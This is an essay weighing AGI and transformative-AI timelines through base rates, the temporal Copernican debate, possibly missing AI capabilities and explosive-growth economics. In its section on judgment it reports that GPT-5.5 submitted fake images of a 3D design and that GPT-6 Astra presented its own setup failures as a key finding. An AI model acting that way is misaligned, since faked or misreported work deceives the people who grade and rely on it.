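**Seventy years of failure.** The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. After n failures and no successes, he put the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). AI research began in earnest with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone seventy years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 1 in 72 chance for the next year, 1 in 73 for the year after if that fails, and so on to 1 in 121 for the fiftieth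 year. The chance of failing every time is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 120/121 = 71/121 = 59%

which leaves a 41% chance of success within fifty years.

However, the rule gives absurdly high odds at the start. With no failures yet, it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/2. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 98% chance of arriving within fifty years.

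**A less optimistic start.** Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy fixed this by choosing a more realistic chance of success for the first year. His central figure was about 1 in 300, based on how often ambitious research programs and other major developments succeed. He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing specific about how AI is progressing. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 300), which is 1 in 370 after 70 years. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure as before gives a 369/419 chance of failing for another fifty years, which leaves about a 12% chance of success.

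Davidson's published estimates are a little higher, partly because he also measured time in research effort and computing power, both of which have grown quickly. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives them as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A straight line between the last two gives about 16% by 2075.

| Base rate | Chance next year | Chance within fifty years |
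|---|---|---|
| One 10 in 12,000 years | 1 in 12,000 | 0.4% |
| Davidson's prior, counting years | 1 in 370 | 12% |
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 72 | 41% |

These figures differ a hundredfold mainly because they rest on different assumptions, made before looking at any AI research. Seventy years of failure can't settle which is right, because that record favors the lower rate by a factor of only about two. Seventy failures in a row would happen about half the time if the chance of success were 1% each year, and more than 99% of the time if it were 1 in 12,000.

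The 12,000-year figure also includes thousands of years in which nobody was trying to build AI or had any way to do so, and those years provide almost no evidence about what a laboratory will do in 2060. Laplace's rule and Davidson's prior are more relevant because they count only the years when people were trying, but they estimate the chance of AGI, not of a 10. AGI could arrive in the 2060s and leave too little time for Newman's robots and materials. On the other hand, both calculations treat 1960 and 2025 as equal attempts, although companies probably spent more on AI in 2025 than anyone had in the field's first forty years.

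Davidson's prior seems the most sensible of the three, but its first-year chance of 1 in 300 is a judgment. A chance of 1 in 100 would raise the fifty-year figure from 12% to 23%.

### The argument that our time is ordinary

Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in space, and the writer Freddie deBoer argues in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that people should be just as reluctant to believe they have a special place in time. He is responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to change everything. DeBoer calculates that if humanity lasts 300,000 years in all and Harari lives to 100, Harari's life will cover 0.33% of human existence, and he asks why the most important period should fall within it. He adds that people have strong psychological reasons to overrate their own era. He accepts that someone has to live at a special time, but he thinks the claim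 that we do is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander first corrects deBoer's arithmetic, since 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%. The correction makes deBoer's case look ten times stronger, but Alexander's main objection is that important events aren't spread evenly over time. By deBoer's reasoning, it would be an astonishing coincidence that humanity came closest to nuclear war within his lifetime, and another that the fastest climate shock in thousands of years did too.

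Alexander says the right calculation depends on what causes the event:

- Asteroids strike without regard to what people are doing, so the chance that the biggest one in human history hits during a given century really is about 0.03%.
- A great playwright can be born wherever there are people. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance that the greatest is alive today is about 7%.
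- Inventions depend on technical and economic progress, and a large share of all such progress is recent.

World output roughly tripled during deBoer's life, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year, so two-thirds of all growth in dollars happened in that time. Alexander prefers to count proportional growth, so that a doubling in ancient times counts as much as a doubling today, and this lowers the share to about 20%. Similar calculations with productivity give 15%, which he takes as the chance that the most important invention so far would fall within deBoer's life. He then defines the singularity as a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because there have been two of those, he doubles the figure to about 30%.

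Alexander acknowledges that these numbers are rough. His 20% implies that world output has grown only about 240-fold in all of history. If the count started at the dawn of farming, when perhaps five million people lived on two dollars a day, deBoer's lifetime would account for closer to a tenth of proportional growth. The 30% estimate is also for a change of about level 9. A level 10 change has at most one precedent, so the same method gives about 15% before any adjustment for the longer history. Applying that to the next fifty years assumes that they will contain about as much progress as the past forty-odd years did.

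Even half of 15% is hundreds of times the corrected 0.033%, so Alexander has the stronger argument about probability. DeBoer is still right that people in many eras have expected the end of the world or the start of a new one, and that anyone's *feeling* that this time is different should count for little, though measurements of what AI can do don't depend on that feeling.

### How much evidence would change the answer

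A single observation can overturn a low starting probability. Alexander gives the example of a baby born in Los Angeles. The prior chance of being born there is about 0.05%, but seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward makes it nearly certain.

How strong the evidence must be follows from Bayes' rule:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a 10 is coming by 2075 than if it isn't. A 12% chance means odds of about 1 to 7, so evidence with a ratio of 7 raises it to about 50%.

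| Starting point | Starting chance | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBoer's share of history, corrected | 0.033% | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| One 10 in 12,000 years | 0.4% | 240 | 2,200 |
| Davidson's prior | 12% | 7 | 66 |
| Alexander's method, one precedent | 15% | 6 | 51 |
| Laplace's rule | 41% | 1.4 | 13 |

AI has improved enormously since 1956, but it might well have done so even if it were going to stall at an 8 or a 9. Suppose the evidence so far is five times as likely if a 10 is coming by 2075 as it is otherwise. Davidson's prior would then rise from 12% to 40%, and the estimate from Laplace's rule would rise to 78%. The 12,000-year figure would reach only 2%. Raising that figure from its original value to even odds would take almost eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a 10 is coming.

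Independent evidence is hard to find. METR's assessment and the AI Futures Project's new dates share much of their data, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the case for a 10, just as multiplying related doubts exaggerates the case against it. AI's weak effects on company profits and finished software are slight evidence against a 10. Robots that build most of their own parts, or AI that learns a new job as quickly as a person does, would be much stronger evidence for a 10 than another high test score, because we probably wouldn't see either if AI stalled at an 8 or a 9.

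## Whether today's AI methods lack something essential

People who doubt that AI will transform the world soon often argue that current systems lack an ability that won't come from scaling, which means training larger models with more data and more chips. The abilities they most often name are learning on the job, learning from few examples, understanding the physical world, judging work that has no clear right answer, and having new ideas.

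### Learning on the job

A model that can't keep what it learns can do individual tasks, but it can't get better at a job with experience. Patel made the fullest case for this in a June 2025 essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, and they didn't improve with practice. His human editors noticed small things and got better, whereas all he could do with a model was rewrite its instructions.

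Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which could never be good enough. Models learned a little within a session, and after he rewrote several bad paragraphs the next suggestion was often good, but they lost what they had learned when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses long sessions into summaries. Patel found that it would then undo improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for them.

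He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn a white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. But he expected enormous gains once somebody solved the problem, because copies of a model could pool what they learned, so one AI could in effect learn every job in the economy at once.

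Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sees a more fundamental problem. According to commenters on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that a system that learned by imitating people can't become a continual learner, one that keeps changing itself as it works, and he doubts that later training could make it one. If he is right, developers need a different design. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel on his site Interconnects that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks a model with well-organized access to a user's files and past results could do what Patel wants.

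There may also be a commercial reason why nobody sells such a model. One commenter points out that each customer would need a separate copy and would have to start over whenever the developer released a better version. So the absence of such a product is only weak evidence that continual learning is hard.

Patel's own test would settle most of this. The test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. If a new copy then did the job equally well using only the first one's notes, Lambert would be right that good notes are enough.

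### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". A model with this weakness needs separate training for each new skill and does badly where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of machine. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw signs of this weakness in AI companies' payments to suppliers for practice environments, which train models in skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learned as people do.

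Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, argued that the difference is a matter of degree. AI learns less from each attempt than a person does and is worse at judging its own work, but it is improving at both. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime of learning, while a single training run would soon use 10^27, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If AI could learn as much per operation as a person does, it would become vastly superhuman almost at once.

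That conclusion depends heavily on how much computing the brain does. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's figure of 10^20 operations a second comes to about 10^29 over thirty years. On that estimate, the same training run would equal only one percent of the computing a brain does in that time, and matching human learning would require far more chips. Greenblatt's position doesn't rest on this alone, though, because he expects that AI, by using much more data and practice, will take over AI research before it learns as efficiently as people.

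Games partly test whether AI can learn as efficiently as people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But players have written a great deal about that game, and the models may have learned from this in training. A fairer test would use a game released after the model's training and give the AI the same number of hours of play as a person. In Patel's debate episode, Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store. That would close the gap with human learning only if the AI didn't need thousands of times as much practice as a person.

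### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text gives a model only a limited description of reality. He thinks language models can't plan reliably because they lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what an action will do. He proposed a different design in 2022 and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples. He wants to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules.

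If LeCun is right about language models, scaling them up could transform office work without producing Newman's second pillar, robots that do physical work about as well as people. The AI results of 2026 provide little evidence either way. Models got better at 3D design and architecture, but they did this work on a computer, without testing whether the buildings would stand.

Erdil also predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Stronger evidence would be a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar home and do chores it hadn't been trained to do. LeCun would be wrong about the method if that robot ran on a scaled-up language model, and right if it ran on one of his world models. AI would have the missing ability in either case, so a forecast for 2075 doesn't depend on which method works.

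### Judgment and messy work

AI is easiest to train on skills where a computer can check the answer. Much professional work can't be checked this way, and an AI that couldn't tell good work from bad would always need a person to supervise it.

The Remote Labor Index tests this with real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, and professionals spent more than 6,000 hours completing them. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The projects include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's, and the score is the share they judge at least as good.

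| Date | Best system | Share of projects done to professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is the best evidence against the claim that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer, because people judged these projects by whether a paying client would accept the work. If the odds of success rose as much again over the next year or so, the score would reach about 95%.

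But some of the rise came from better tools around the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how a second AI in the July tests inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. The November record also depends on a single model, because Anthropic reported scores of only about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

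In the July tests, AI also judged AI's work poorly. Automated graders rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times as highly as people did. On one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, and a grader could detect this only by opening the file and inspecting the shape. Asking a model to check a piece of work again won't help much if it can't detect the flaws.

The index leaves out much of what makes work messy. Each project starts with a written brief and ends with a set of files, and half of the projects took a professional less than 11.5 hours. None requires persuading a colleague or remembering what a client disliked months earlier.

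Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees either.

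Other experienced users have been more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the Wharton professor Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and finds its remaining weaknesses hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His definition of AGI covers intellectual tasks done on a computer and leaves out most whole jobs, so his impression is compatible with Epoch's results.

Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that work. The judgment gap will have closed when the same happens with planning research, and when AI and human graders agree on projects that are new to both.

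### New ideas

An AI that could only recombine what people already know might still be very useful, but it would be less likely to find the ideas needed to close the other gaps. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls the missing skill hyperpolation. Interpolation fills in between known examples, extrapolation continues a pattern past them, and hyperpolation extends the pattern in a direction in which the examples never varied. Another commenter replied that people find this hard too, so AI's difficulty with it doesn't prove that the methods are inadequate.

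The most dramatic evidence of 2026 came from mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, and in October OpenAI released about 700 further results. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Several independent checking programs confirmed it.

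In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said he was "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody can yet tell whether this proof contains either. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

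Both possibilities challenge the view that AI can't do original research. If the proof contains a deep new idea, AI helped find one. If it doesn't, then a problem that seemed to require new ideas could be solved without them, and the same may be true of problems in AI.

The results are much weaker evidence that AI can choose what to work on, because people had stated the famous problems decades or centuries earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. The results also count against Marcus's view less than one might expect, because Lean is a symbolic program that follows explicit rules, and a neural network working with Lean is roughly the sort of hybrid he has recommended.

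Outside mathematics, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, but people had posed those problems too.

Patel suggests testing an AI's originality by training it only on text from before 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity. This test is too demanding, since people needed another two centuries of mathematics and experiments to get there. A cutoff of 1910 would be fairer, because the AI would have about what Einstein had. An AI would also show originality if it invented a concept that mathematicians adopted for their own work.

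### Why Patel changed his mind

By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, because he had come to think that AI would soon do the research needed to solve continual learning.

Mathematics persuaded him because he thinks AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so an AI that works through thousands of minor conjectures does little for them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models, and it can run an experiment to find out. Trying thousands of small ideas is therefore very useful to the company, even if the AI never invents a new theory.

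He also argues that past breakthroughs needed less originality than people think. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years before it appeared in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the promise of attention, the transformer's central technique, which lets a model connect distant parts of a text.

Patel saw signs that the change had begun, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

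Kokotajlo had made much the same argument in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by the end of 2028. He reasoned that once AI sped up research, an idea that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months. Patel's reversal is therefore better evidence of how fast he thinks research can go than of how hard continual learning is.

The economics blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this will soon lead to general superintelligence. People with long timelines think general superintelligence will have to wait for data from fields outside AI, and METR's findings don't address that. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at running large clusters of chips within a few years.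 He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

Patel's answer about data comes from a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, which doesn't take expertise in other fields. This is a good answer where people have already written down the relevant knowledge. It doesn't help much with the things an experienced nurse notices about a patient that nobody has recorded, which an AI would have to learn by being on the ward.

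### Why a missing idea matters less over fifty years

If today's AI methods lack an essential idea, that delays a level 10 only until someone finds it. The table shows the chance of finding one missing idea, or three unrelated ones, assuming the chance of finding each stays the same from year to year.

| Yearly chance of finding each idea | One idea, 5 years | One idea, 50 years | Three ideas, 5 years | Three ideas, 50 years |
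|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 92% | 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 0.01% | 6% |

If AI lacks three abilities and has a 5% chance of acquiring each one in any given year, it will almost certainly not have all three by 2031 but probably will by 2075. If the chance is 1% a year, Newman's fifty-year claim is unlikely to be true. So skeptics about the near term need a further argument to reject that claim, either that several ideas are missing or that each is very hard to find.

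The search for new methods is large. LeCun's company and Sutskever's are both pursuing them, and the biggest laboratories could assign far more of their staff to the problem. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten expect them to do so if scaling stops working, since they have little reason to risk trying a new design while larger models keep getting better.

But some scientific problems stay open for generations despite sustained effort. Physicists have been trying to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics for about a century. The Riemann hypothesis lasted 167 years, although many of the best mathematicians worked on it. Neuroscientists still don't know how the brain learns so much from so little, and the answer may be the idea that AI needs.

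AI researchers can try a new way of learning on a small model in days, whereas physicists can't build an experiment powerful enough to test most theories of quantum gravity. But the yearly chance could still fall. In 2025, Patel argued that it would drop sharply after 2030, because the computing power used for training was growing more than fourfold a year and couldn't keep doing so. Suppose the chance of finding a single missing idea is 10% in each year through 2030 and 1% in each year after that. The chance of having it by 2075 is then 58%, compared with more than 99% if the rate had stayed at 10%.

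## Whether economic growth can accelerate again

Even AI with no missing abilities would have to change the world to count as a 10 on Silver's scale, and a change that large should usually show up in economic output. Newman thinks history supports expecting such a change. His Second Thoughts essay describes two thousand years of world output as "hyper-exponential", meaning that the percentage growth rate has been rising. If that pattern resumed, an enormous change by 2075 would fit the long-run trend. But growth has been roughly steady since 1950, so anyone who relies on this trend has to explain why the acceleration stopped and what could restart it.

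### An equation that reaches infinity

An economy that grows by 3% every year grows exponentially, and so does one that grows by 30%. Growth is faster than exponential only if the rate keeps rising. In the simplest equation for this, the rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. The growth rate stays constant if B is 0, and it doubles when output doubles if B is 1. For any B above 0, each doubling of output takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years, so output reaches infinity on a definite date.

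David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, estimated B at 0.55 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). At that value, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next three doublings would take 13, 9, and 6 years. Output would have doubled infinitely many times by about 2060.

Nobody takes the infinity literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, though they apparently chose the exact day as a joke. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

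### Fitting the equation to history

Kremer (1993) gave an economic reason for the pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that for most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so population could grow only as fast as technology improved. He also assumed that twice as many people produced twice as many ideas, which everyone could use because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so B is 1.

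Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years.

| Year | World population | Yearly growth until the next date in the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Between 1500 and 1960, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold, which is close to what the theory predicts. Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more people at the start developed technology faster. That comparison is better evidence for his mechanism than the shape of a single curve.

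Roodman studied output instead of population, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks such as plagues to the equation, hoping to make infinite output only one possible outcome, but it remained nearly certain. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and the chance of never reaching it was 1 in 10^69. That chance is absurdly small because the calculation allows for bad luck and errors in fitting, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

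*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plainer account of the model, also describes where it goes wrong. For each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while at all four dates since 1990 it was low in the simulated range. So the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

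On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. The curve therefore implies growth of about 9% in 2026, roughly three times the actual rate.

### Guesses, steps and a straight line

The early figures are partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and Roodman both used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman calculated output for 10,000 BC by multiplying four million people by $400 each, his estimate of bare subsistence. Most of his early output data are therefore derived from the population guesses and can't confirm them.

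The shape of the curve is also disputed. One of Newman's readers looked at his graph on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line, and saw several straight segments, the latest beginning around 1950. On this view, the growth rate has risen a few times and stayed constant in between. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a model of this kind in 2000, with separate exponentials for hunting, farming and industry.

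Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, rejected the claim that growth was proportional to output until the twentieth century, based on the premodern evidence. In the discussion beneath his essay, he called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that premodern growth was messy, with a rough upper limit in each era. He also gathered radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, which a single world curve would obscure.

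Roodman replied that B doesn't have to be 1, since any value above 0 gives accelerating growth. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in steps, but pointed out that this doesn't rule out another explosion, because Hanson had extrapolated from the earlier steps to a new era in which output doubles in days or weeks. Roodman still gave significant weight to the possibility that all the steps are in the past.

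If growth comes in steps, people should expect to see steady growth just before the next one. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every two years, while everything else grows at 3% a year. After five years, total growth is still about 3.2% a year. After 15 years, the new sector is a tenth of the economy and total growth is 7%. After 22 years, it is half of the economy and growth exceeds 20%.

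In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems right. Two or three accelerations are too few to predict when the next will come, but they do show that the growth rate can change. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century* that today's rate can't last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it. That limit doesn't rule out steady growth until 2075.

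### Buying workers with output

Kremer's mechanism also suggests why acceleration stopped. For thousands of years, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this change to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of output per person over the past 150 years in the most advanced economies. Davidson adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in most plausible models ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires a rising population.

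If machines could do people's work, the economy could again turn output into more labor. Roodman illustrates the effect on growth with an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labor, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input. This triples each input from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

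This example assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out what happens if they do. The result depends on r, the returns to research effort, which also decides whether AI research can speed itself up. It also depends on d, which measures how output responds when investors buy more of every input they can. If doubling those inputs doubles output, d is 1. Growth accelerates if

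r + d > 1

The best estimate of r for the American economy is about 0.32. That is far too low for research alone to sustain explosive growth, but if labor can be bought, d only has to exceed 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think d probably would, unless some important input such as land or energy can't grow fast enough. This makes the economy-wide loop easier to start than the loop inside an AI laboratory, provided AI can replace workers.

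They also calculate whether expanding the AI workforce could produce explosive growth, which usually means more than 30% a year, without any new technology. In their model, it could if the equipment to run one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They assume that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, which puts the cost at $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow explosively.

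The answer depends mostly on the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If matching a worker takes ten times as much as assumed, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. At Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate of 10^20 operations a second, the computing to match one worker would cost $1.5 billion. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, they would fall by a factor of ten in a little over eight years, but a factor of 100,000 would take about four decades. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse its result.

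Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a feedback loop in which investment pays for chips, chips automate tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30% if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, without assuming such AI is developed. They considered regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judged each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they warn that their estimate extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

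### When the slowest tasks set the pace

Many economists expect much less, because they think the tasks AI can't do will limit output. They call these tasks weak links. For example, a car factory with unlimited engines but a fixed supply of tires can make only as many cars as it has tires for.

The weak links matter more when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is lower. At σ = 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey. Someone who covers half the distance instantly and the rest at the usual speed arrives in half the time, so their average speed doubles. Likewise, unlimited automation of half of all tasks only doubles output, and unlimited automation of nine tenths raises it tenfold.

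For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the gain as

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − share automated))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Shares here mean shares of today's costs, and automation means that machines do those tasks in unlimited amounts.

| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
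| One third (about half of all wages) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited AI for everything office workers do would raise output by less than a fifth, even though that work makes up a third of the economy. Similarly, studies of programmers found that far more code led to only slightly more finished software.

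The formula assumes that the people and equipment AI replaces don't move to other tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they all do. At σ = 0.5, they get a hundredfold gain from automating nine tenths of tasks, because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers and machines. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since only some office workers could become nurses or electricians, and retraining them would take time.

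Economists also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily equipment replaces labor, and think σ would have to be below about a third to prevent massive gains. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is just below that. Much of the dispute between these two papers is therefore about a number that nobody has measured for an economy full of AI.

Weak links can also keep explosive growth from showing until late. Suppose σ is 0.5, workers don't move to other tasks, and AI takes over another 2% of today's tasks every year for fifty years.

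| Year | Tasks automated | Output compared with the start | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.02 times | 2% |
| 25 | 50% | 2 times | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 5 times | 10% |
| 45 | 90% | 10 times | 20% |
| 48 | 96% | 25 times | 50% |

Most of the gain comes in the last few years, as the final bottlenecks disappear. If AI could never do the last 5% of tasks, output would stop growing at 20 times its starting level. Weak links therefore make a 10 by 2075 unlikely if some important tasks can't be automated, but only delay it if all of them eventually can be.

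### What economists project

To project AI's effect, Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti first estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Machines already in use would have kept improving, but people improve slowly, so the tasks left to them would have limited productivity growth.

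They then simulated two futures in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation.

| | AI continues past patterns | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the early years | About 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Little changed | 9.6% |
| By 2060 | Incomes 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |
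| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | |

Only the second future contains anything like a 10 before 2075, and the explosion there takes about forty years from the simulation's start in 2020. Jones and Tonetti regard the two futures as extremes and expect a mixture. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also argues that growth won't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

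The historical data behind these projections are less reliable than the equations. Nobody keeps records of which tasks were automated when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe their numbers as preliminary, and the numbers vary between versions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario.

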